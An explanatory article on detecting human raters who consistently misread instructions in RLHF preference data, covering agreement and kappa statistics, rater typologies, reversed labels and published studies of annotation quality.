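# Detecting human raters who consistently misread instructions in feedback data

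## How instructions, raters and preference models fit together

Companies that build language models rely on human judgement to decide what counts as a good answer. They pay *raters* to read a prompt and two candidate responses, and to pick one according to written instructions. The company then trains a second model, the *preference model*, to predict those picks, and tunes the language model towards responses that the preference model scores highly. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Research papers also call raters annotators, labelers or crowdworkers, and many call the preference model a reward model.

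The procedure works only if raters apply the rule that the instructions state. Some raters consistently apply a different rule in good faith. For example, a rater asked which response is more accurate may always pick the longer one, and a rater asked to pick the worse response may keep picking the better one. A consistent mistake of this kind is a *misreading*. Unlike a moment's inattention, it leaves a pattern in the data, so a developer has some chance of finding it. That chance depends on what the developer records at each step and how many people judge the same comparison.

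*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the simplest version of the pipeline into four steps. Raters rank outputs, and the developer combines the rankings where several raters judged the same output. The developer then trains a preference model on the combined rankings and uses that model's scores to tune the language model.

### From the instructions to a stored label

In an invented comparison, a user asks how to read their partner's text messages without the partner noticing. Response A explains how to install hidden monitoring software. Response B declines, warns that secret monitoring may be illegal, and suggests talking to the partner. A rater sees the two responses side by side and has to choose between them.

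The instructions for that choice can be intricate. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes part of the instructions that OpenAI gave raters for InstructGPT, an early model tuned in this way. Outputs should be helpful, truthful and harmless. The instructions define each term with examples and explain what to do when these goals conflict. Truthfulness and harmlessness usually outrank helpfulness, unless one response is much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the task is not high-stakes. These rules applied to the final evaluations, whereas raters had put helpfulness first when labeling the training data. A conscientious rater who kept putting helpfulness first in the final evaluations would have been applying the wrong rule.

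Many interfaces record more than which response the rater prefers. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes a five-point scale running from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no tie option. Developers commonly reduce these ratings to a binary label before training. For NVIDIA's *HelpSteer3-Preference* dataset, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) also had raters justify each choice in a sentence or two.

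Little of this has to be stored in the training file. Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*, part of the documentation for a model-training library, describes a preference record with three fields: "prompt", "chosen" and "rejected". If the developer wants harmless answers and the rater has followed the instructions, the record for the invented comparison holds the user's question as "prompt", response B as "chosen" and response A as "rejected". The format has no field for the instructions or the rater's identity, so a developer who wants to trace a suspicious label back to a person has to keep that information separately.

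### From stored labels to a tuned model

A preference model takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, r. Developers usually connect these scores to human choices through the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

Suppose the model gives response B a score of 1.5 and response A a score of 0.5. The gap is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will prefer B to A 73% of the time. If the scores were equal, the prediction would be 50%. The prediction depends only on the gap, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%.

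Training adjusts the scores to fit the records. For each record, the developer computes a loss, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), which is small when the chosen response scores higher. With the scores above and B stored as "chosen", the loss is about 0.31. Swapping the two labels increases the loss to about 1.31, and the next training step then raises A's score and lowers B's.

One judgement can provide data for many such steps. To save time, Ouyang and colleagues showed raters between four and nine responses per prompt and asked for a full ranking. Four responses make six pairs and nine make 36, so one reversed ranking would put as many as 36 reversed pairs into the data.

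In the last stage, the language model writes responses to fresh prompts, the preference model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model to write responses that score higher. InstructGPT's training also penalised the model for drifting too far from its starting point. Direct preference optimization (DPO) updates the language model on the same chosen and rejected pairs without training a separate preference model (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025, *How Humans Help LLMs*).

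### How developers choose and check raters

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages and ranked model responses, and the researchers compared the results with their own labels. Candidates also wrote answers to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded out of seven, and named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. Ouyang and colleagues describe "soft cutoffs" of 75% agreement on both flagging and ranking, and six out of seven on the writing, but they used their judgement to make the final selection.

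Successful candidates went through onboarding, received detailed instructions for each task, and could ask the researchers questions in a shared chat room. The researchers rewrote instructions that proved confusing or inconsistent. All 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey agreed that the instructions had made their task clear. This is weak evidence that they had understood it, since a rater who misreads an instruction may still find it clear.

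Anthropic screened raters on their writing and conversation rather than on agreement. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) guessed that people who wrote well and held interesting conversations with the model would also judge well. They looked at the roughly 20 most prolific raters on the crowdsourcing platform Mechanical Turk, who had produced about 80% of the data, and kept those whose dialogues were sophisticated and varied. When they measured agreement afterwards, researchers and raters agreed only about 63% of the time. A check on writing can miss a fluent writer who misreads the instructions and picks the wrong response. Because so few raters produced so much of the data, one such writer would account for a noticeable share of it.

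Whether to test raters against the developer's own answers depends on what the developer wants from them. Coyne argues that such a test treats raters as stand-ins for the developer, expected to decide as the developer would. When the aim is instead to learn what a population prefers, he thinks that test and high agreement among raters are both the wrong standard, since people may simply differ. The idea of misreading applies mostly when raters stand in for the developer, because the instruction then has an intended meaning that a rater can miss.

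Developers can keep checking raters during the work with *test comparisons*, or gold items, whose correct answers under the instructions they know in advance. *Reward Lightning* (2026), which collected preferences between videos, mixed in hidden test pairs at a rate of 5% and discarded the data of anyone who failed them. Before the main round, its raters judged pilot batches of 200 pairs and discussed their disagreements, repeating this until their level of agreement stabilized.

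A developer can also have an expert re-judge part of a rater's work, but this gets expensive. Liu and colleagues estimated how many labels an expert must inspect to tell a fully attentive rater from one who sometimes guesses. On three of four preference datasets, the estimate was between 100 and 500 labels, because many comparisons were so close that careful people disagree on them. They point out that if a rater produces 1,000 labels a week, a company that can afford that much checking could hire the experts to do the rating instead.

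Much of current practice is not public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model has been released with all of its human preference data and an account of how the developer collected it. He says AI companies buy labels from specialist vendors. A smaller contract, worth around $500,000, might run for six weeks with weekly deliveries. The early batches are used for calibration, and the buyer expects to discard more of them. Many newer teams use AI judgements instead of human raters, and nobody outside the leading companies knows how those companies combine the two. Wang and colleagues give one of the fuller public accounts from 2025. They used more than 6,400 raters from 77 countries and regions, who worked through two vendors. Raters needed a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software for coding questions. They could search the web but not consult a language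 model.

### Overlap and agreement

*Overlap* is the share of comparisons that several raters judge independently. It is complete in the NVIDIA data, which has three to five raters on every comparison, and in MultiPref, a research dataset with four labels for each of 10,461 comparisons. But when *ResponseRank* (2025) used MultiPref for training, it kept one label in four at random, "to simulate typical RLHF data collection". Similarly, one of the source datasets for *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had a single rater on most comparisons, and only a small subset was usable for studying disagreement.

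The main reason to collect only one label per comparison is money. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a practitioner's handbook, puts the price of a human comparison at $2 to $5 with three raters per pair, for datasets that run to 100,000 pairs or more. There is also a statistical reason. With a budget for 30,000 labels, a developer can cover 30,000 comparisons once or 10,000 comparisons three times. Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar proved in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) that the first option trains the better model once rater quality passes a threshold, provided that new examples cost almost nothing. Their experiments on image classification supported this result. They judged the options by the accuracy of the trained model. A developer who also wants to know which raters have gone wrong loses information by using one rater per comparison, because there is no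 second label to compare with the first.

When two raters judge some of the same comparisons, the simplest measure is the *agreement rate*, the fraction of those comparisons on which they make the same choice. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues reported 72.6% agreement among the raters who produced the training data. Agreement was 77.3% in a second group that had taken no screening test and produced no training data. In an earlier OpenAI project on summaries, researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time. More recently, *TaP* (2025) found almost 80% agreement among human raters on 300 samples. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they preferred the same response as before in 68% of them. So a rater who disagrees with a colleague on a quarter of comparisons is not unusual.

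Agreement rates flatter raters, because two people tossing coins over two responses would agree half the time. *Chance-corrected agreement*, usually written as kappa, removes that part:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than chance. If chance agreement is 50% and ties are ignored, InstructGPT's 72.6% agreement becomes a kappa of about 0.45. The correction matters most when nearly all answers fall into one category. In *PairPref* (2026), two people checking benchmark material gave the same verdict 97.75% of the time, but kappa was −0.010 because they chose one verdict so often that they would have agreed 97.77% of the time by chance.

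Agreement figures also depend on whether they are calculated before or after filtering. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, a variant that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. They calculated it after keeping only the three labels that agreed best on each comparison and dropping the comparison if those three still lay more than two points apart. If three raters mark a pair −2, −2 and +2 on the dataset's scale from −3 to +3, the filter drops the comparison. If a fourth rater marks it −1, the filter keeps the comparison and drops only the +2. This removes outlying labels from the data, so the kappa describes only the labels that remain. The filter doesn't track raters across comparisons, so it can't show whether the same person keeps giving outlying labels.

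### Ten raters, one of them reversed

Suppose the ten raters answering the question about the partner's messages are instead told to pick the *more harmful* of two responses, an instruction that Bai and colleagues used. The developer still wants a harmless model, so the software stores the response each rater rejected as "chosen". Nine raters follow the instruction, but the tenth picks the less harmful response every time. This misreading of direction is a *reversal*, and the software flips the tenth rater's picks like everyone else's.

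| | A rater who follows the instruction | The tenth rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picks as "more harmful" | A: how to install hidden monitoring software | B: declines and suggests talking |
| Stored as "chosen" | B: declines and suggests talking | A: how to install hidden monitoring software |
| Stored as "rejected" | A: how to install hidden monitoring software | B: declines and suggests talking |

The tenth rater's record is complete and correctly formatted, and it trains the preference model to score the monitoring instructions above the refusal. If the ten raters share the work equally and each comparison goes to one person, a tenth of the dataset consists of records like this one. With three raters per comparison and a majority vote, the other two would outvote the tenth rater whenever both were right.

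A developer who looks only at average agreement may miss the reversal. If all ten raters judge the same comparisons and the other nine make no mistakes, the 36 pairs of raters without the tenth always agree, and the nine pairs that include the tenth never do. Average agreement across the 45 pairs is 80%, higher than either InstructGPT figure, and if chance agreement is one half, kappa is a respectable 0.6. The reversal shows only when the developer calculates each rater's average agreement with the others, which is eight times out of nine for the nine accurate raters and zero for the tenth.

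## Misreading, random noise, adversarial rating and honest disagreement

The tenth rater in the invented example never agrees with the other nine. Carelessness cannot explain that, because a rater who guessed would agree with them about half the time. The rater may have misread the instruction, may be giving wrong labels on purpose, or, less plausibly, may hold views about harm opposite to everyone else's. The developer's next step depends on the cause. Explaining the instruction again should help a rater who misread it, but it may have no effect on one who is mislabeling on purpose. A rater who understood the instruction and sincerely disagrees may need no correction.

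### Definitions

A *misreading* occurs when a rater consistently applies a different rule for choosing between two responses from the one in the instructions, believing the two rules are the same. *Random noise* consists of errors that the content of the responses does not predict, such as a slip of the mouse or a guess at the end of a long shift. An *adversarial rater* gives wrong labels on purpose and may adapt to avoid detection. *Honest disagreement* arises when raters understand the rule but answer differently because applying it takes judgement. For example, two raters who both know to pick the more harmful response may weigh a breach of privacy against a risk of injury differently.

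| | Misreading | Random noise | Adversarial rating | Honest disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does content predict which labels differ? | Yes | No | Yes if the rater flips labels, no if the rater picks at random | Yes, for someone who knows the rater's views |
| Does the rater repeat the answer on a second showing? | Mostly | Often not | Depends on the tactic | Mostly |
| Do other raters share it? | Sometimes, if the wording misleads many people | No | Only if they collude or use the same tactic | Often, among people with similar values |
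| Does clarification change it? | Usually | Little | Not reliably | No |
| Does the rater adapt to checks? | No | No | Possibly | No |

Misreading and honest disagreement look alike in most rows. Both depend on the content being rated, and both tend to recur when the rater sees the same comparison again. *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset of human ratings of prompt harmfulness, illustrates how honest disagreement depends on content, because predictions tailored to the individual rater were significantly more accurate than predictions based on the consensus. Only the clarification row separates the two cleanly, and a developer has to go back to the rater to fill it in.

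### Forms of misreading

The tenth rater's mistake, a *reversal*, is the simplest form, and it makes every label wrong.

A rater who uses the *wrong criterion* makes errors only when it favors a different response from the right one. If the longer response is also the more accurate in 70% of comparisons, a rater who judges length instead of accuracy is right 70% of the time. InstructGPT's raters agreed with one another at about that rate, so such a rater would hardly stand out. The wrong criterion can also be subtler than length. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third.

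With a *shifted threshold or scale*, the rater judges the right quality in the right direction but sets the cutoffs between ratings in the wrong places. For example, the instructions might reserve "A is much better" for differences that would change what the user does next, while the rater chooses it for any preference. This error matters if the developer trains on the strength of preference, but disappears if the ratings are reduced to a binary label.

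A rater can also follow the main rule but miss an exception. For example, InstructGPT's raters were instructed to prefer the safer response unless the other was much more helpful and the request was low-stakes. A rater who missed that exception would always pick the safer response. If the exception applied to one comparison in twenty, the other nineteen labels would be correct.

Finally, a rater may apply the right rule to the *wrong scope*. For example, a rater who is asked to score only the assistant's last reply may score the whole conversation instead, and give 90 out of 100 to a last reply with a serious factual mistake because the three replies before it were excellent.

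### Agreement with others and with oneself

Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, proposed a way to interpret disagreement by combining two measurements. *Reliability* is agreement between raters. *Stability* is each rater's agreement with their own earlier answers. Crossing the two gives the *reliability–stability matrix*:

| | Low agreement between raters | High agreement between raters |
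|---|---|---|
| High agreement with oneself | Varied perspectives, a subjective task | A straightforward task, good data |
| Low agreement with oneself | An ambiguous or difficult task, or poor data | Systematic errors, or a change in values |

Abercrombie and colleagues expected the bottom-right cell to be nearly empty, because people who contradict themselves could agree with one another only by chance, through mass spamming, or because public opinion changed between the two rounds.

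No cell is specific to misreading. If half the raters misread an instruction and everyone sticks to their own reading, agreement between raters is low and self-agreement is high, so the data fall under "varied perspectives". If all the raters misread it in the same way, the data fall under "a straightforward task, good data". Misreading doesn't fall under "systematic errors", because a misreader gives the same answer twice. Group averages can hide a single misreader, as they did with the tenth rater, so the developer has to calculate both measurements for each rater separately.

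Raters often disagree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie and colleagues had 16 crowdworkers label 50 items for each of four language tasks, including spotting offensive text and judging sentiment, and repeat the work two weeks later. Workers gave the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, while pairs of different workers agreed in 66.7%. Individual self-agreement ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so no worker was dramatically more consistent than the rest. The researchers deliberately chose items on which earlier raters had disagreed, and people may well be more consistent on ordinary items. Still, a developer should expect a misreader to be only about as consistent as other raters on similar material.

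Abercrombie and colleagues concluded that their experiment had failed to validate the matrix as a way to distinguish subjectivity from ambiguity. Two language researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, with kappas between 0.02 and 0.47, and their final marks showed no significant relationship with the two agreement measures. The matrix is still a useful reminder to collect repeat labels, which few researchers report. A search of more than 80,000 papers on language processing found 56 that measured self-agreement.

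### Where typologies of crowdworkers put honest mistakes

Crowdsourcing researchers have sorted workers into types since well before RLHF, mostly to get rid of cheats. Vuurens, de Vries and Eickhoff (2011) presented an early scheme in *How Much Spam Can You Take?* They collected 850 judgements from 33 Mechanical Turk workers, who rated the relevance of documents to search queries on a five-point scale. The researchers then compared each judgement with the majority's.

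| Type | Share of workers | Average share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Proper: follows the task with adequate precision | 55% | 0.75 |
| Sloppy: reads the material but judges poorly | 6% | 0.45 |
| Random spammer: answers without reading and hides it | 21% | 0.20 |
| Semi-random spammer: answers a few questions properly | 9% | 0.52 |
| Uniform spammer: mostly repeats one label | 9% | 0.35 |

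The "sloppy" category includes well-meaning workers who misinterpret the task, workers who lack the ability to do it, and workers who have a different frame of reference, so it mixes misreading with incompetence and honest disagreement. The category contained two people.

A worker who reverses the scale might be rejected before that point. Vuurens and colleagues identified random spammers by the average squared distance between a worker's answers and the estimated correct ones, reasoning that honest workers' mistakes fall close to the correct answers. Suppose an honest worker thinks that 1 means "most relevant" on a five-point scale when it means "least relevant", and that the correct answers are spread evenly over the five points. The worker's average squared distance would be 8, while someone picking numbers at random would score 4. Vuurens and colleagues rejected workers above 1.2 in their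 simulations, so the honest worker would be among the first removed.

In *Understanding Malicious Behavior in Crowdsourcing Platforms*, Gadiraju, Kawase and colleagues (2015) gave 1,000 workers a 34-question survey that included two attention checks. 568 workers passed both checks, and 335 of them answered everything perfectly. Five experts sorted the other 665 workers, including the 432 who had failed a check, into types. "Fast deceivers" typed gibberish or pasted the same text repeatedly. "Smart deceivers" gave irrelevant answers in the required format. "Ineligible workers" ignored the entry conditions, and "gold standard preys" followed the instructions but failed an attention check. "Rule breakers" gave partly useful answers that ignored a specific instruction, for example by listing fewer keywords than the five a question required.

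Gadiraju and colleagues describe rule breaking as a behaviour of malicious workers, but someone who misread "at least five" as "up to five" would also count as a rule breaker. About 65% of the 233 workers who passed the checks without answering perfectly were rule breakers. The study's "maliciousness" score is the share of a worker's open-ended answers that the experts found unacceptable, so a worker who misread every question in good faith would get the maximum score. The experts agreed closely on the sorting, with an agreement coefficient of 0.94, but they were sorting by behaviour, and Gadiraju and colleagues acknowledge that nobody can learn a worker's real intentions from the responses alone.

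These schemes help a buyer decide whose work to discard, and the rater's motive hardly matters for that decision. Motive does affect how far others can reuse the resulting figures. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) observes that any definition of a spammer includes some raters and excludes others. A published spam rate may therefore include an unknown number of people who misunderstood the task.

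### Why the labels cannot reveal intent

Replace the tenth rater with a saboteur who understands the instruction perfectly and reverses every answer. For each comparison, the honest misreader and the saboteur both pick the response that the instructions rank lower. The two explanations give the same probability to every possible set of labels:

P(labels | misreader) = P(labels | saboteur).

By Bayes' rule, the labels therefore don't change the relative odds of the explanations. Collecting more labels or using a better statistical model won't help as long as the saboteur only flips labels.

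Raykar and Yu (2012), in *Eliminating Spammers and Ranking Annotators for Crowdsourced Labeling Tasks*, call an annotator "malicious" if their labels are wrong more often than chance would produce. They mention failure to understand the criteria only as a cause of random labels. Their mathematics requires no assumption about motive, and they note that an algorithm can flip a malicious annotator's labels and use them. But a developer who took "malicious" literally would accuse the tenth rater of sabotage based only on an error pattern.

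The most direct evidence of intent is how a rater responds to clarification. Suppose a developer thinks misreading and sabotage are equally likely, and expects 90% of misreaders but only 30% of saboteurs to change their answers after a clear explanation. If the rater changes, the odds of an honest mistake rise from 1:1 to 3:1. If the rater doesn't, they fall to 1:7. The result is never conclusive, since a saboteur can comply for a week and then resume.

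Answers to test questions also help distinguish deliberate reversal from honest mistakes. Vuurens and colleagues warn that spammers know about test questions and may answer honestly on easy, unambiguous items that look like tests. A rater who reverses ratings by mistake has no reason to treat those items differently and gets them wrong too. Correct answers on obvious tests combined with reversed answers elsewhere therefore suggest intent. This inference is less reliable when a rater applies the wrong criterion. If the better response in every test is both more accurate and longer, an honest rater who judges length will pass all the tests and still get real items wrong.

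### Hard cases

*Ambiguous instructions.* If the only instruction is "pick the more helpful response", a rater who rewards information and a rater who rewards emotional support have both read it correctly, because no stated rule favors either interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues call this *measurement non-invariance*, a term from psychological testing for when the same question measures different things in different people. They argue that the question should be repaired, whereas a real difference in values may call for a model that adapts to individuals. A fair test of misreading is whether the developer can point to words in the instructions that rule out the rater's interpretation. If the developer adds those words later, only ratings made after the change can count as misreadings.

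Suppose a rater understands that harmless answers should win but thinks the policy is paternalistic, and picks the monitoring instructions on principle. This is not a misreading, so explaining the guideline will not change the rater's choice. If the developer wanted the rater's own opinion, it is honest disagreement. If the developer wanted raters to stand in for the company, the rater is knowingly giving labels that are wrong under the instructions, which meets the definition of adversarial rating. "Adversarial" is a harsh word for someone who may object openly, but the effect on the data is the same as that of deliberate sabotage.

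A rater's reading of the instructions can drift with fatigue. For example, a rater might compare accuracy carefully in the morning but slide towards picking the longer response by late afternoon. The afternoon labels contain a misreading if the rater still believes that this is the task, but random noise if the rater has begun to guess. Any claim that a rater's reading is stable should therefore specify a time span, because repeating an item after five minutes may miss a change that repeating it the next morning would reveal.

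Gadiraju and colleagues found a decline of this kind within a single survey. Among workers who passed the attention checks and started with an acceptable answer but later gave an unacceptable one, nearly 60% first did so at the fourth open question. The researchers acknowledge that fatigue or boredom could be responsible. Because everyone saw the questions in the same order, the fourth may also have been a worse question.

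Fatigue and distress could also change what a rater sincerely prefers while leaving their understanding of the instructions intact. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that raters who work for long periods under strain, for example on prompts about abuse or self-harm, may come to favour responses that offer immediate and unconditional emotional validation. They call a sustained change in the rater's condition a *rater state shift*, and a label that reflects the condition instead of a stable judgement a *rater state confound*. If a fraction f of labels come from shifted raters, and the shift raises the probability of choosing one kind of response by δ, the average probability becomes

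p₀ + fδ,

where p₀ is the probability without the shift. With f = 0.2 and δ = 0.15, a 50% preference becomes 53%. Further labels collected under the same conditions estimate the 53% more precisely and never bring it back to 50%.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk offer a hypothesis and an audit plan, but no results yet. Their most direct prediction is that a rater's preference for unconditional validation rises with cumulative exposure to distressing content. Testing it requires records of individual raters, which companies keep private. A company could check whether labels drift within sessions, after allowing for changes in topic, model version and instructions, and they accept that stable labels would count against their hypothesis. They propose that outsiders sample model responses to 200 prompts, split evenly among traumatic events, loneliness, neutral requests and borderline safety questions,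 and measure how quickly and how strongly the responses validate the user's feelings. Such an audit could find a pattern in the models but could not show that tired or distressed raters caused it.

### Answers with no stable opinion behind them

The four-way distinction assumes that a rater who understands the question has some view to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters often have none. Survey researchers have known since the 1960s that people answer questions they have no opinion on, and give a different answer when asked again. Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish these answers, called *non-attitudes*, from *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever the wording makes salient.

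They looked for non-attitudes and constructed preferences in PRISM, an existing dataset of scores that people gave to chatbot replies. They found 44 cases in which one person had scored identical replies from the same model at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale, and classified 25 as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One rater had given a routine reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. The proportions are rough because the researchers classified cases by judging whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content.

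In *PluriHarms*, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. Three pairs of prompts were essentially the same request in different words, and in 16.7% of cases the same person's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 and 0 to two versions of a request for help defeating a nuclear reactor's safety systems.

To see whether this affects group verdicts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each rater. They divided the variance of the rater's scores within a theme, such as privacy, by the variance expected if they grouped that rater's scores at random. Raters below the median ratio gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than those above it. Filtering out the high-inconsistency raters flipped the majority verdict, harmful or not harmful, for 18.6% of prompts.

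The 18.6% figure should be read with care because the paper's appendix does not explain how it relates to the simulation described there. In that simulation, which used five raters per prompt, 17 prompts flipped when only the more consistent raters took part and 11 when only the less consistent did. The ratio is also an imperfect measure of wavering. A careful rater who gives low scores to mild privacy questions and high scores to severe ones will have a larger variance within the theme than a rater who gives everything 90, so the filter may remove some discerning raters. Ghafouri and colleagues say that whether such filtering improves a preference model is an open question.

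The filter does not detect a rater who misreads the instructions consistently. For example, a rater who thinks that 0 means "extremely harmful" and 100 means "harmless" will record 100 − x where a correct rater would record x. Subtracting every score from 100 does not change the variances, so the two raters have the same inconsistency ratio. The gap between repeated ratings also stays the same. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" can pass every consistency check.

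Another test by Ghafouri and colleagues could detect the reversed scale. For four pairs of prompts, they decided in advance which prompt was more harmful, and in 31 of 392 cases a rater scored the pair clearly the wrong way round. One person gave 100 to a request for a story about children tormenting a cat and 6 to a more graphic version. They interpret such answers as non-attitudes but concede that confusion about the scale could also explain them. A rater who reversed the scale should tend to get all four pairs wrong, while a rater with no opinion should get only some wrong.

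A consistency filter used alone can even increase a misreader's influence. If a developer starts with ten raters, one of whom consistently gives reversed labels, and drops the five least consistent, that rater's share of the labels rises from 10% to 20%.

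## Why raters misread instructions, and what audits of preference data show

Developers seldom ask raters which rule they thought they were applying, so most of what researchers know about why raters misread instructions comes from comparing the instructions and interfaces with the labels raters gave. The evidence is patchy, and much of it dates from 2019 to 2022, when OpenAI and Anthropic described their data collection in some detail.

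### Vague and changing guidelines

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic deliberately let raters mostly decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant, hoping that varied data from many people would be worth as much as a smaller dataset with stricter checks. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes the part of the project in which raters tried to provoke a model into behaving badly. The researchers did not define "harmful" there either, because they considered the concept complex and subjective.

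Raters interpreted the instructions in very different ways. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) grouped the raters' prompts by topic and found that some asked about violent crimes, while others asked whether time only flows forward, or what the model would write in alphabet soup. People also judged the same conversation differently. Ganguli and colleagues had three reviewers read each of 1,000 conversations and rate how far the rater had succeeded in making the model "say something bad". Agreement (kappa) among the three reviewers and the original rater was 0.32 on a five-point scale. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, and to 0.55 when they also left out the original rater.

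None of this is misreading, since Anthropic had stated no rule. Partway through the project, however, it sent about 30 selected raters new suggestions, including one to treat factual inaccuracy, or at least confident inaccuracy, as harmful. Bai and colleagues mention no such message to the larger group of raters, who mainly did the harmfulness task. So one rater may have picked a confidently wrong response as the more harmful while another picked the ruder one, each following the guidance they had. The change in InstructGPT's priorities before its final evaluations could have caused similar disagreements among raters.

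### Examples that teach the wrong lesson

Developers use worked examples to fill in what definitions leave out. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, gave OpenAI's raters a few lines of instructions and dozens of comparisons labeled by the researchers. They noted that the instructions did not completely define the task. The raters had to infer the rest by guessing which feature of each example made the answer right.

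Raters can easily infer the wrong rule from an example. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asks what flights from Dallas to Atlanta cost. The guidelines rate a response as bad if the assistant invents a price, and as good if it admits it has no current information but gives a rough estimate. They also rate "I can't do internet searches, so I can't help" as good, though less helpful. The intended lesson is that the assistant should not make things up, but a rater could instead learn to reward any admission of ignorance.

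Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, reproduce a label from Anthropic's data that is consistent with this mistake. A user asked which breed of dog is the smallest, and the rater preferred a response that began "I don't really know" to one that asked a clarifying question. But the rater may have found both responses useless and just picked one, and a single label isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

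### Scales and reversed questions

In an early version of their project, Ziegler and colleagues asked raters to score responses from 1 to 10. Good raters often ranked the responses in much the same order but used different parts of the scale, so the researchers had to normalise the scores. Scores also drifted over time, because raters adjusted to the changing quality of the model's output. The researchers switched to asking raters to pick the best of four responses.

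Raters comparing responses can't score everything too high or too low, but they can still answer the question in reverse. Those who usually pick the better response have to work against habit when asked for the worse one. The same problem occurs in questionnaires, where some people answer negatively worded items as if they were worded positively.

A software bug can cause a similar reversal even when raters make no mistakes. While Ziegler and colleagues were training a model to write cheerful text, a coding error flipped the sign of the reward. Raters had followed an instruction to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, so the model learned to write only sexually explicit text. The researchers were asleep during training and noticed the problem only after it had finished. When preferences in a dataset look reversed, it is worth ruling out a bug before blaming a rater.

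### Judging something easier

Some instructions require a judgement that the rater cannot make, or that takes longer than the pay allows. Ganguli and colleagues did not know whether their raters had the expertise to judge answers about building bombs or making methamphetamine. A rater without that expertise can judge only how dangerous an answer sounds. Most of these raters earned a fixed sum per set of conversations, and some saved time by reusing one prompt template with different words filled in.

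Bai and colleagues told raters that "lying isn't helpful". They also warned, on a separate page of expanded instructions, that the assistant often fabricates websites and that raters should view any link with suspicion. Raters still often preferred responses containing links that did not work. They may not have opened the separate page, or they may have read the warning and not bothered to click. Only the first would be a misunderstanding of the task, but the labels look the same in both cases.

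*Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2024) tested more directly whether raters substitute one judgement for another. Crowdworkers marked specific types of error in model responses, while a separate group gave each response an overall score from 1 to 5. The first experiment covered 900 responses and included decoys that a model had written for a different prompt. The instructions were to judge factual accuracy in absolute terms, so a true statement about the wrong topic should have counted as accurate, but raters still marked the decoys down for factual errors. Raters scored the decoy below the response next to it more than 97% of the time, so inattention does not explain the result. Hosking and colleagues suspect that raters' general impression of each response influenced their answers about specific errors.

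In the second experiment, the researchers used hidden instructions to make models write more or less assertively, then compared the crowdworkers' error reports with their own careful checks of 300 examples per error type. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and missed more when the response sounded assertive. When the model wrote hesitantly, crowdworkers reported more factual errors than in ordinary responses, while the researchers found fewer. Overall quality scores also correlated with perceived assertiveness (0.68).

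A rater who mistakes confidence for accuracy is using the *wrong criterion*, apparently in good faith. Hosking and colleagues acknowledge that their own labels only estimate the truth. Their results also describe raters as a group, so a few who always trust confident prose could produce the same averages as many who sometimes do.

### Two opposite questions in one interface

Anthropic's 2022 project gave raters two tasks that were easy to confuse. In the helpfulness task, raters chatted with a model and picked the more helpful and honest of two responses at each turn. The harmfulness task used a very similar interface, but raters picked the more harmful response. Because the harmfulness task could be upsetting, Bai and colleagues frequently invited raters to stop and do the helpfulness task instead. A rater who moved between the tasks had to switch rules each time, and one who forgot would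 produce reversed choices like those of the invented tenth rater.

Neither Bai and colleagues nor Ganguli and colleagues report that this happened, and the design gave some protection against it. The raters' stated goal was to make the model misbehave, and the conversation continued from whichever response they picked, so someone who kept picking the milder response would have seen the conversation move away from that goal. At the end, raters also scored their own success from 0 to 4, which reminded them of the goal.

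The researchers were unlikely to notice a rater who did get it wrong. They dropped comparisons on which the rater had expressed only the weakest preference, but a rater who has the question backwards can still be confident. They also tried having raters review one another's conversations, but raters who discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores, so a low score did not reliably identify bad work.

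Bai and colleagues measured 63% agreement between researchers and raters on about 320 comparisons, but we can't tell from this average whether some raters consistently misread the instructions. Suppose nine raters in ten agreed with the researchers 66% of the time, and the tenth was equally perceptive but reversed every answer, and so agreed 34% of the time. The average would be about 63%. A group with no reversals and slightly harder comparisons would have the same average.

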